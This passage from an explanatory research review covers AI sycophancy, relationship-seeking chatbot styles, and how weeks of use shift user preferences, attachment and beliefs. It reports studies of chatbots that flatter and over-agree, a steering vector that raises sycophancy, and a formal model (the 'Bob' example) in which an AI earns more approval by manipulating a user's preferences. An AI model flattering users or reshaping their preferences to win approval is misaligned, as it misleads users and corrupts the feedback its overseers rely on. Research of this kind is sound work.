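| Trust | 3.73 | 4.26 (baseline) |

People trusted the baseline persona more than the one that best resisted false claims, but they didn't rate either sycophantic persona significantly above the baseline.

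In a second task, 198 other people drafted two emails, about a wrong delivery and noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from a persona. People with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, and those with the soft-sycophantic persona added about 7. The final emails did not differ in quality, and the personas did not differ in how often people changed their opinions in the policy discussions. The blunter, objective persona therefore had no measurable benefit in these tasks.

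Naveed and Fain can't say whether people noticed the sycophancy, because each participant met only one persona and the questionnaire had no question about whether the assistant flattered them or agreed too readily. The researchers caution that the ratings don't show people knowingly preferring wrong answers, since they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The objective persona was also instructed to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its tone rather than its independence. An assistant that corrected them kindly might have been rated higher, but ChatGPT's menu doesn't offer that combination. Until a study tests tone and independence separately, high approval is weak evidence that a style serves people well, which is a problem for developers who train models on approval ratings.

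There is good evidence that people don't want unlimited agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,510 people make decisions in tasks such as investing money, forecasting earnings and sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants talked to an ordinary chatbot before some decisions, and before others to a more sycophantic one, instructed to make them confident in the way they were leaning. Afterwards they chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation, knowing that the choice might count. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable (both p < .01), and were slightly less keen to use it again (p < .10).

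The ordinary chatbot in that experiment was itself sycophantic, since about 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Even so, it moved people's decisions away from that leaning on average, and it made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer.

These results conflict less with Study 5 than they seem to, because Study 5 compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that had validation removed and one built to argue, but didn't offer the ordinary assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already supply about as much validation as people like. The task probably matters too. Someone deciding how much to invest has a clear reason to want counterarguments, while someone describing a quarrel with her sister may want something else.

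### How use changes the alternatives

Mira could talk about that row with her friends or with the AI in another style. Ibrahim and colleagues' first four studies are about this wider choice.

Study 1 asked 228 people how much they would value different kinds of support, either from an AI or from someone close to them. They wanted more emotional support (d = 0.77) and more esteem support, meaning validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64), from the person. They had no significant preference for practical information. In Study 2, 391 people discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and esteem support (d = 0.73), the two kinds that people in Study 1 had wanted more from a person, but not on information.

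One conversation shifted expectations slightly. In Study 3, 592 people each named a confidant, talked to one of two chatbots, and then imagined raising the same matter with the confidant. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18, p = .03) and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small, but they complicate the case for trying several styles, because trying a sycophantic one may slightly change the standard by which a person judges everything else.

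Study 4 lasted three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, many involving a questionable choice, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. This design made effects of sycophancy especially likely to appear, so everyday use might have smaller effects.

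People still preferred to get advice from friends and family, but this preference was weaker in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), though they didn't spend less time with people and their emotional wellbeing was no different. The likeliest explanation is that people were comparing their friends with the chatbot, since friends hadn't measurably become less understanding. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13, and lower satisfaction was more closely associated with this smaller gap than with how understood people felt by the chatbot.

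*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift among 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned impersonal topics. These are stated preferences, which may not match what people do. The chatbot had no instructions to offer emotional support, so ordinary use seems to have been enough to produce the shift.

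A difference of 0.19 points in social satisfaction is too small for Mira to notice, and even if she did, she would have no reason to blame her assistant. She might find a friend a bit slow to get the point one evening. By the time she compares the styles again, her friends may seem a slightly worse option than they did on day 1.

### Liking a companion and doing well with it

*Confiding in AI* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton, tests whether the conversations people like having with Replika are also the ones that do them good. It uses data from *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), an experiment in which Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant overall effect of Replika on people's social health or relationships.

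The thesis covers 36,027 turns of conversation from 52 of the Replika users. Its author coded both sides of the conversations and compared the codes with users' self-reported preferences and wellbeing. Preference and wellbeing didn't correlate. Users who liked Replika more tended to praise it and write to it as someone closer to them, but they also expressed more distress and more repetitive negative thinking. Users whose self-esteem, social health and loneliness worsened tended to show a largely different set of signs of distress.

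This is a useful warning against treating satisfaction as a measure of benefit, but the evidence is weak. If each user counts once, a correlation among 52 people has to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest link in either direction. The associations also don't show cause. Unhappy people may have got more out of having something to talk to. Everyone in the sample used the same app, so nobody was choosing between styles. The result suggests that people's liking for a companion is a poor guide to how they are doing, but it gives no reason to think that they prefer what harms them.

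### Choosing to feel understood

None of this proves that the majority in Study 5 made a mistake. They said they had found the adviser that understood them, without claiming it was the best one, and feeling understood is a good thing to want from a conversation. People often choose which friend to ring on the same basis. Participants in Study 4 also consistently felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the others.

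The comparison with friends also assumes that a person has sympathetic friends to call. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for health and relationship advice. Access to supportive people affected whether respondents used one, and some LGBTQ+ respondents thought a chatbot might be less biased against them than the people they knew offline. For someone without supportive people around her, a chatbot that takes her side may be clearly better than what she has. But LGBTQ+ respondents reported using chatbots for these purposes less often than the others did, and their worries included sycophancy.

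The three chatbots in Study 5 had the same instructions on tone but differed in how they treated the user's views, so participants probably said the sycophantic one "understood me best" because it agreed with them. A participant who wanted to feel understood got that and made no mistake. But if she thought the chatbot had grasped her situation more accurately than the others, she may well have been wrong, and three turns gave her little chance to find out.

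A chatbot chosen for comfort also gives advice. In Study 4, the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other two chatbots' advice, and people reported stronger intentions to act on it. Someone who chooses a style for company on a bad evening can still end up sending a message the chatbot encouraged.

If Mira tries three styles and picks the warm one because it makes her feel understood, her choice is better informed than if she had picked it from a menu. She knows how the style feels, which no description could have told her. If she is authorising only a manner of speaking to her, that may be all she needs to know. But if the warm style also agrees too readily, she won't learn from three friendly replies how often it agrees when she is wrong, or how her friends will seem to her in three months.

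A longer trial would show Mira more, but it would also give the style more time to influence her judgment of it. She can't live the same month twice, once with each style, and compare the effects on her. Researchers can approximate this comparison by randomly assigning many people to different styles, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did in a month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI, meaning models that act to build a bond with the user. Mira could read the results before she chose.

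## How weeks of use change liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction call the pleasure an experience gives "liking" and the drive to seek it again "wanting". The two usually go together, but people can keep scrolling through a feed long after they have stopped enjoying it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that liking and wanting can also diverge over weeks of talking to relationship-seeking AI. The relationship-seeking model in their experiment joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have lived experiences, gradually disclosed things about itself and showed a personal interest in the user.

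Their trial also bears on the problem of endogenous preferences, because the researchers assigned the styles at random. If the groups given different styles were alike on average at the start and led similar lives during the month, a difference in what they want at the end comes from the style.

### Setting the dose

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model runs:

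h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the original activations, v for the steering vector and λ for the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 the researchers add the vector, which makes the model very warm and sociable. At λ = −1 they subtract it, which makes the model cold and formal.

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues used language models to write thousands of examples, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They searched for the list of numbers that made the first kind of reply more probable when added to the model's activations and the second kind more probable when subtracted. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model whose activations outsiders can change, at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people found that the model became more relationship-seeking roughly linearly as the dose rose, without becoming less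 coherent.

Steering a model to be friendly is harder than instructing it to be, but users can undo an instruction. When simulated users demanded a different manner halfway through a conversation, instructed models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. Steering therefore kept participants at the level of friendliness they had been assigned, but it also made the treatment less like a product, since users can tell ChatGPT to stop gushing.

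The vector changed sycophancy as well as friendliness, with sycophancy rising steadily from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a somewhat narrower range of λ. This rise fits what Ibrahim and colleagues found when they trained models to be warm. Some of what participants enjoyed, or came to miss, may therefore have been the AI agreeing with them.

The doses were realistic for the time. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at a dose of 0.28. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the figure may be out of date.

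### What people enjoyed

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and each person's dose stayed the same throughout. The researchers also randomly assigned half to discuss personal and emotional matters and the other half to debate UK policy. Independently, half had a model that remembered earlier conversations. Everyone earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing weeks. Of those enrolled, 1,820 reached the final session.

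Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes and answered a follow-up survey after a month without the AI. The researchers randomised the dose within this group too, but not who had one session and who had a month of them.

After each conversation, people in the main trial rated how engaging the model was from 0 to 100. In the first session, ratings were 11 points higher among people with relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) than among those with relationship-avoiding models (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points.

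Engagingness fell by 0.17 points a session for relationship-seeking models and rose by 0.19 for relationship-avoiding ones. Between the first session and the twentieth, that adds up to a fall of about 3 points out of 100 and a rise of between 3 and 4. The fall is small, and the relationship-seeking models were still ahead at the end. Habituation, a weakening response to something through repeated exposure, explains only about half of the narrowing gap, because it accounts for the fall but not the rise.

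Participants enjoyed the warm models more but didn't rate them significantly more helpful. Average helpfulness ratings for the two kinds of model differed by only 0.22 points (p = .83), and the difference didn't change significantly over the month.

Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, around λ = 0.5. At λ = 1 people liked the model less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. If the same holds for commercial products, the style that influences a user most may be one that seems pleasantly normal to her, since an effusive style might put her off before it had much effect.

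### What people came to want

The main measure of wanting was how strongly participants agreed each Friday with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress. Averaged over the month, it was 6.04 points higher for relationship-seeking models than for relationship-avoiding ones. It also rose by 1.92 points a week across all doses, and more steeply at higher doses, though the evidence for the steeper rise is modest (p = .045).

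People with relationship-seeking models felt 10.34 points better understood by them, but this feeling weakened over the month at every dose, and faster at higher doses. The researchers contrast this with a human relationship that is going well, in which the novelty wears off while the bond deepens and becomes more rewarding.

At the end of the month, people with relationship-seeking models also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.83 points after adjusting for their answers at the start. Discussing emotional matters had a similar effect, of 7.50 points. This stated likelihood is closer than sadness to what psychologists mean by wanting. The increase is also fairly direct evidence that a style can help create a preference for the kind of product that uses it.

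Because self-reports can mislead, the researchers added a behavioural test. They said they were about to shut down the servers and let participants choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% chose to do it. These participants had reported much more separation distress than those who left at once (65.6 against 35.9).

Overall, people didn't say goodbye significantly more often to relationship-seeking models than to relationship-avoiding ones (p = .39), partly because those who had used the coldest model for a month said goodbye to it unusually often. Of those who did, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other levels of relationship-seeking.

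The single-session group helps show whether these effects take weeks to develop. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session, and a single session had no significant effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later. Both comparisons suggest that repeated use matters, but people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from people who sign up for one session. The month-long group also answered the companionship question just after their last conversation, while the single-session group answered it weeks after theirs, so some of the gap between the studies could be due to how recent the experience was.

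The rise in separation distress has a similar weakness. Most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model, so it may reflect the coming loss rather than a growing need for it. This doesn't affect the comparison between doses, since all participants faced the same ending.

### Four profiles

Averages can hide the people who matter most, so Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each participant. Liking combined the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was, and wanting was the weekly rating of separation distress. Each person's trends could rise or fall, which gives four profiles:

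| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers see signals of dependency in the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less. The 13.8% who liked it more and wanted it less seem to have enjoyed it without coming to need it. But in the largest group, 45.2%, liking and wanting both increased. Wanting the AI more could be a sensible response to enjoying it more.

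A profile depends only on the direction of the two trends. Someone whose enjoyment fell and whose sadness rose by a fraction of a point has the same profile as someone who is miserable and can't stop. The method also pulls each person's estimated trend towards the group average. Average sadness was rising, so some people whose sadness barely changed probably count as wanting more. The 23.0% is therefore best read as the share of people who drifted in a worrying direction, some by very little.

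To compare the risk between styles, the researchers used the number needed to harm (NNH), a measure from epidemiology. It gives the number of people who must be exposed to a risk for one more person to be affected than would have been otherwise:

NNH = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The number needed to harm (NNH) was 23 for relationship-seeking AI compared with relationship-avoiding AI, which is a difference in risk of 1/23, or about 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the odds ratio of 1.28 that Kirk and colleagues report, this implies that roughly 21% of people with relationship-avoiding models had the dependency profile, against 25% of people with relationship-seeking ones. Most people with the profile would have had it with either kind of model.

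The number needed to harm (NNH) of 11 reflects a change in both style and topic, because it compares people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking model to people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one. The odds ratio of 1.70 implies that roughly 27% of the first group and 18% of the second would have the profile, a difference of about 9 percentage points. With 110 people in each group, that is about 30 people compared with 20.

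Mira talks to a warm assistant about almost everything, so her evenings resemble the riskier condition. But the menu lets her change only the style, and she would presumably take the same troubles to a neutral assistant, so 23 is probably the more relevant figure for her choice. It is also less certain than the result for style and topic together (p = .025 versus p = .002). The tests were one-sided, meaning that they looked only for an increase in risk, and the p-value of .025 would be about .05 in an ordinary two-sided test.

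The trial assigned styles at random, which lets the researchers attribute the differences to the style, but it means that the participants, unlike Mira, didn't choose theirs. People who choose warmth might enjoy it for longer than people who are assigned it, or they might become attached faster. Kirk and colleagues asked participants beforehand what they wanted from an AI, and classed 56% as enthusiasts and 44% as sceptics. The average results held after adjusting for this, but the adjustment doesn't show how much the effect on someone who would have picked the warm model differs from the average. The participants were also paid to come back, whereas real users can leave if they get bored or talk late into the night if they get hooked.

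### Health and beliefs

Growing attachment would be less troubling if people were also doing better. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month, and combined them into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Between users of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models, emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a sizeable average benefit or harm over four weeks unlikely.

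People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations (p = .03). But they were no worse off than the single-session group, and the policy debaters had improved. Kirk and colleagues suggest that confiding in the AI may have led people to miss a benefit more than it harmed them, but this again depends on comparing two groups that the researchers didn't randomise.

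Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.53 points more than relationship-avoiding models did, but this benefit shrank over the month. A brief lift at the end of a bad day is still worth having, even if it doesn't change a person's score on a depression scale.

People with relationship-seeking models also placed them 14.48 points closer to "friend" on a scale from "tool" to "friend", although the average participant still leaned towards "tool". This view had formed by the end of the first week and didn't change after that. After the month, these participants also thought that AI systems in general seemed more conscious (by 11.01 points) and were somewhat more inclined to believe that they really are conscious (by 4.93 points). The increase in belief that they really are conscious didn't appear after a single session.

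Among people whose model had no record of earlier conversations, those with relationship-seeking models rated theirs 13.2 points more personalised than the others did. The Future of Privacy Forum draws a clear distinction between personality and personalisation, but a user can evidently mistake one for the other.

These beliefs matter for consent because autonomous authorisation requires substantial understanding. Three months of use teach Mira how a warm style feels, but if she is like the people in the trial, that use may also make her more likely to think the assistant is conscious or remembers things it doesn't. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI could be conscious, but a friendly tone is poor evidence either way. So by day 90 she may know how the style feels but understand the assistant itself less well than when she started.

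### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In the closest comparable experiment, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions significantly affected any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

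This result may not conflict with the British trial, which found clear effects on attachment, because the two trials tested different things. An engaging voice is probably a weaker treatment than a model built to seek a relationship. The American trial was also smaller, with about 330 people for each kind of text or voice, while the British one had about 400 at each of its five doses. Neither trial found that a warmer or more engaging AI measurably improved or harmed people's health.

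The two trials also agree about preferences, if we count the shift towards confiding in an AI that Shi and colleagues found, apparently among the same 981 people. In both trials, then, a month of conversation changed what people said they wanted without a matching change in how they were doing.

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is harder to interpret. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Random assignment can't settle which, because participants chose how much to talk. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reported from the same trial that people using voice had better emotional wellbeing after adjusting for time spent talking. That adjustment has the same problem, since using voice can affect how long someone talks.

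Outside the trial, Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. Most of the people they studied used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small number of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Only a minority regarded ChatGPT as a friend, even among the heaviest users of its voice mode. This suggests that we can learn little from averages, including those in both trials, about the few people for whom a chatbot matters most, who may include Mira.

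### Attachment and addiction

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo and published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The review concluded that the studies fall short of showing either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion, which words like "dependency" invite, that a quarter of users are on the way to addiction.

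The conclusion depends on strict definitions of attachment and addiction. In classic attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it when distressed, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from it. Addiction involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing it despite conflict and harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance doesn't by itself meet that standard.

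By these definitions, the British trial measured only part of attachment. It measured separation distress, which is one of the four functions, and its question about wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions comes close to another. No question covered whether the AI gave people the confidence to go out and do other things. The dependency profile is even further from addiction, because a person can have it without losing control of anything. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They found no sign that people pursued the AI despite harm to themselves, and suggest that the more likely problem is heavy use crowding out healthier activities.

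This is a narrative review that doesn't claim to cover every study. The records of its original search didn't survive, so the team had to check the sources again in a second phase. Its finding that 12 studies don't establish addiction also doesn't rule out addiction.

Other researchers think it does happen. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, describe people hooked on escapist role-play, on artificial companions and on endless chains of questions. They compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of addiction, according to a University of British Columbia summary, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, which adds that this is not yet a clinical diagnosis. Such posts are good evidence that some people struggle to stop, but not of how many, since people with no problem have little reason to post about it. In a viewpoint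 article, *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) also propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, mainly out of concern for people vulnerable to psychosis. The article mostly offers a framework and does little to test it.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of this literature, cites a definition of generative AI addiction as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping. Impram and Szabo would want separate evidence of each, and evidence of damage to the person's life.

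Researchers disagree about what distress at losing an AI means. When Replika removed its erotic role-play, users reacted with grief and anger, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) likens to withdrawal, even if no clinician could diagnose it. But people also grieve for things that were good for them. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an October 2026 editorial, tries to distinguish withdrawal from this kind of grief. It proposes that the warning sign is a repeated inability to adapt when a particular AI relationship changes, with lasting distress or disruption to daily life, and it acknowledges that a meaningful bond can support a person. This seems the right place to look, though the editorial doesn't present it as an established syndrome.

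Mira's consent doesn't depend on how this argument is resolved, because the style could have influenced her wish to keep it without her being addicted. Addiction would raise the separate worry that she can't act on her own judgement, but nothing about her suggests she is addicted.

### What Mira's answers show on day 90

Mira could give several reasons for answering yes to the day 90 message about whether she'd like to keep her style. The trial provides evidence for trusting some of those reasons more than others.

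If she says she still enjoys talking to the assistant, that is fairly good evidence that she does. In the trial, warm models became slightly less appealing with use, so her enjoyment has lasted after some of the novelty wore off. The company can learn more from her answer than from her ten-second choice on day 1.

If she says the assistant helps her, its warmth probably isn't inflating that judgment, since participants' ratings of helpfulness hardly depended on style. For the same reason, her judgment is an argument for keeping the assistant but not for keeping it warm. It also doesn't prove that she benefits, because someone can find advice helpful and be worse off for taking it.

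Mira's feeling that the neutral style is cold deserves less weight, because she has hardly used it. The warm models had their largest advantage in the first session, before people had got used to the cool ones. If she tries the neutral style for five minutes on day 90, she will be comparing a first impression with a three-month habit. Nobody in the trial switched styles midway, so we don't know how quickly she would adjust, but the participants who started with a cool model found it more engaging over time.

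Her weakest reason is that she would miss the assistant. Separation distress rose at every dose, including the coldest, so she might well say the same of a neutral assistant after three months. Her remark may mostly reflect how long she has used it and the thought of losing it. Her wish to have a warm AI in future is more specific to the style, but the style itself seems to strengthen that wish, without a measurable improvement in health to justify it. It is still her wish, and whether its origin counts against it is more a philosophical question than a psychological one.

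These findings apply to Mira only as probabilities. The trial lasted four weeks, and she has used the assistant for nearly thirteen, so the trends may have since levelled off or continued. She could easily belong to the 45.2% who enjoyed the AI more as they came to want it more. Her yes is a weaker clue to whether the style is good for her than whether she enjoys her evenings with the assistant as much as she did in the second week, if she can remember. If she looks forward to them more but enjoys them less, her yes on day 90 is poor evidence that the style is good for her.

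## How a system that learns from choices also shapes them

In the British trial, each participant talked for a month to a model whose warmth stayed the same. But companies retrain commercial assistants, partly on how users react, so the style of Mira's assistant may be changing in response to people's preferences while it changes hers. This is a feedback loop, in which a system learns from choices that its own earlier outputs influenced.

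The loop might start when the assistant consoles Mira after a bad day and she taps the thumbs-up button. The company pools her rating with millions of others and uses them to train its next model, which then consoles people a little more readily. Mira gets used to that. A month later a plain answer seems curt to her, so she taps thumbs-down, and the company collects that rating too.

The earlier formula for Mira's preferences treated her style as fixed. With a loop, there are two moving parts:

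Pₜ₊₁ = f(Pₜ, Sₜ, Eₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = g(Sₜ, Rₜ)

As before, P is Mira's preferences, S is the assistant's style and E is the rest of her life. R is users' reactions, which depend on what they already prefer and on the style they have just encountered. Suppose that by day 90 Mira and her assistant suit each other perfectly. The style may have moved towards her preferences, her preferences may have moved towards the style, or both. Satisfaction scores look the same in all three cases.

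The loop can run for one person or for everyone at once. An assistant with a memory can adapt to Mira alone, as Replika adapts to each of its users. When an assistant is trained on pooled feedback, her own ratings hardly count among millions, so the style she gets mostly reflects what other people approved of, and if she adapts to it, she is adapting to their tastes.

### A model of a runaway loop

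Recommender systems, software that picks the next video or product to show someone, raised this problem well before chatbots did. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) models the problem mathematically. It examines when a person's interests would drift without limit from where they started, which the paper calls degeneracy.

Their model gives a user's interest in an item a number, μ, which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. In their simulation, the chance p that she clicks on an item is 1/(1 + e^−μ), so an interest of zero means a 50% chance. Each click raises her interest by a small step δ, and each time she ignores the item her interest falls by δ. On average, then, showing her the item once changes her interest by

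δ × (2p − 1)

At μ = 0 the average change is zero. At μ = 1 she clicks about 73% of the time, so her interest rises by 0.46δ on average, and at μ = 3 it rises by 0.91δ. At μ = −1 it falls by 0.46δ. A mild like or dislike therefore tends to strengthen, and it strengthens faster as it grows.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, if a system keeps showing a user an item forever, the user's liking or dislike for it grows without limit. The change in interest at each step must have a maximum size, and once interest is strong enough in either direction, the average change must strengthen it by at least some fixed amount.

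This result assumes a simple system that shows the same item every time. Whether interests drift without limit depends on how the user responds to exposure, and the recommender affects only how fast they drift. To measure that effect, the researchers simulated five recommenders that each showed five items at a time. With four of them, the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five. Drift was fastest with a recommender that had exact data on which items reinforced interest most, and next fastest with one that had exact data on the user's current interests and always showed her favourites. It was slower with two standard methods that sometimes try unfamiliar items, and slowest with random selection. Better predictions sped up the drift because a recommender that can predict what someone likes will keep showing it to her.

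The safest remedy in the model is to limit how often anyone sees a given item, which requires a steady supply of new ones. A style setting instead gives the user the same style in every conversation. If tastes in style behaved like the interests in this model, Mira's would be moving toward an extreme.

In the British trial, enjoyment moved towards the middle instead, with warm models becoming slightly less appealing and cool ones slightly more. The feedback model also uses a single number for interest, so it can't describe people who enjoy something less but want it more, as some did in that trial. It is still useful for showing that a feedback loop can escalate without anyone intending it, and for identifying the assumption that has to hold for this to happen.

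### Estimating the shift in advance

Designers could try to find out how a recommender will change people's preferences before they release it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen to infer a user's preferences and predict how they would change. They could then use the model to simulate a user's interactions with a proposed recommender, step by step, and see how the simulated preferences shifted.

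That still leaves the question of which changes are bad. Lacking a theory of good preference change, they settled for "safe shifts", changes they trusted not to be especially harmful. One benchmark was the user's initial preferences. Another was the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that picked at random, a rough substitute for having no recommender. In training, they rewarded the system for showing things the user would also have valued under these preferences.

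They compared two recommenders trained for long-term engagement, one with this correction and one without. The scores below are totals for the same recommendations, measured against different preferences.

| Preferences used to judge | Without the correction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at each moment | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those she started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those she would have had with random picks | −1.09 | 4.57 |

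The uncorrected recommender looks better if we ask only the people it has changed. By the standards they started with, its value was slightly negative. The correction fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight, but a company that earns its money from engagement might disagree.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the setting so that a recommender would benefit from shifting their preferences. The forecasts were also imperfect. When the researchers trained an uncorrected recommender on the learned model of users, that model estimated its total score at 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. The forecast still ranked the corrected system above the uncorrected one, but it greatly overestimated the score of the uncorrected system, which was the more important one to catch.

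### What happened with real viewers

Experiments on real people have found weaker effects than one might expect from these models. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that looked like YouTube and drew on its actual recommendations. Across four experiments, 8,883 participants watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

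In three of the experiments, people watched a starting video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations at a time, for 15 to 30 minutes. Some got an even mix of recommendations from the two political sides, while others got mostly recommendations from the same side as the video they had just watched. In the fourth, the researchers assigned people a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

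The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. Liu and colleagues say this doesn't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, susceptible group. They also describe an experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues in which automated accounts with a history of extreme viewing switched to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the old history, so the system's adaptation to a user's choices seems fairly easy to reverse on that platform.

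These results are a reason to doubt that the 2019 theorems describe YouTube. But the experiments covered at most one turn of the loop. Nobody retrained the recommender on the participants' choices, and one session gives preferences little time to build up. Opinions about gun control also rest on years of politics, family and news. Mira had formed her taste in chatbot styles only about ten seconds before she first acted on it, so it could well be easier to change.

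Tone may matter more than viewpoint. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, commenting on a later experiment with feeds on the social network X, said that adjusting the ideological mix often does little, while interventions aimed at animosity have a measurable effect. The experiment ran at the height of the 2024 US election and measured only short-term effects, and hostile posts differ greatly from a friendly assistant. Still, it may be more relevant here than the YouTube experiments, which varied political content, because a relational style works through emotional tone.

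### When the AI can change how it is judged

A recommender chooses from things that other people made, whereas a chatbot composes each reply for a particular user. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a model general enough for both. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. A Markov decision process consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, rules for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and a reward function that scores each step. The system's goal is to maximize its total score.

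The standard model has one fixed reward function. In the dynamic-reward version, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates the AI, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. The AI's actions can change θ, so she may score the same action differently at different times, partly because of what the AI did in between.

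Their main example is Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy content or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and being shown the content at −100. But the content turns him into a believer, and he then scores seeing more of it at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI stops showing it to him, he returns to his natural state.

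Suppose the AI aims for the highest total of real-time approval, so that Bob scores each step by whatever preferences he has then. Over H steps, leaving him alone earns 10H. Influencing him every time costs 100 once and earns 100 at each later step:

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Influence him every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
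| 10 | 100 | 800 |

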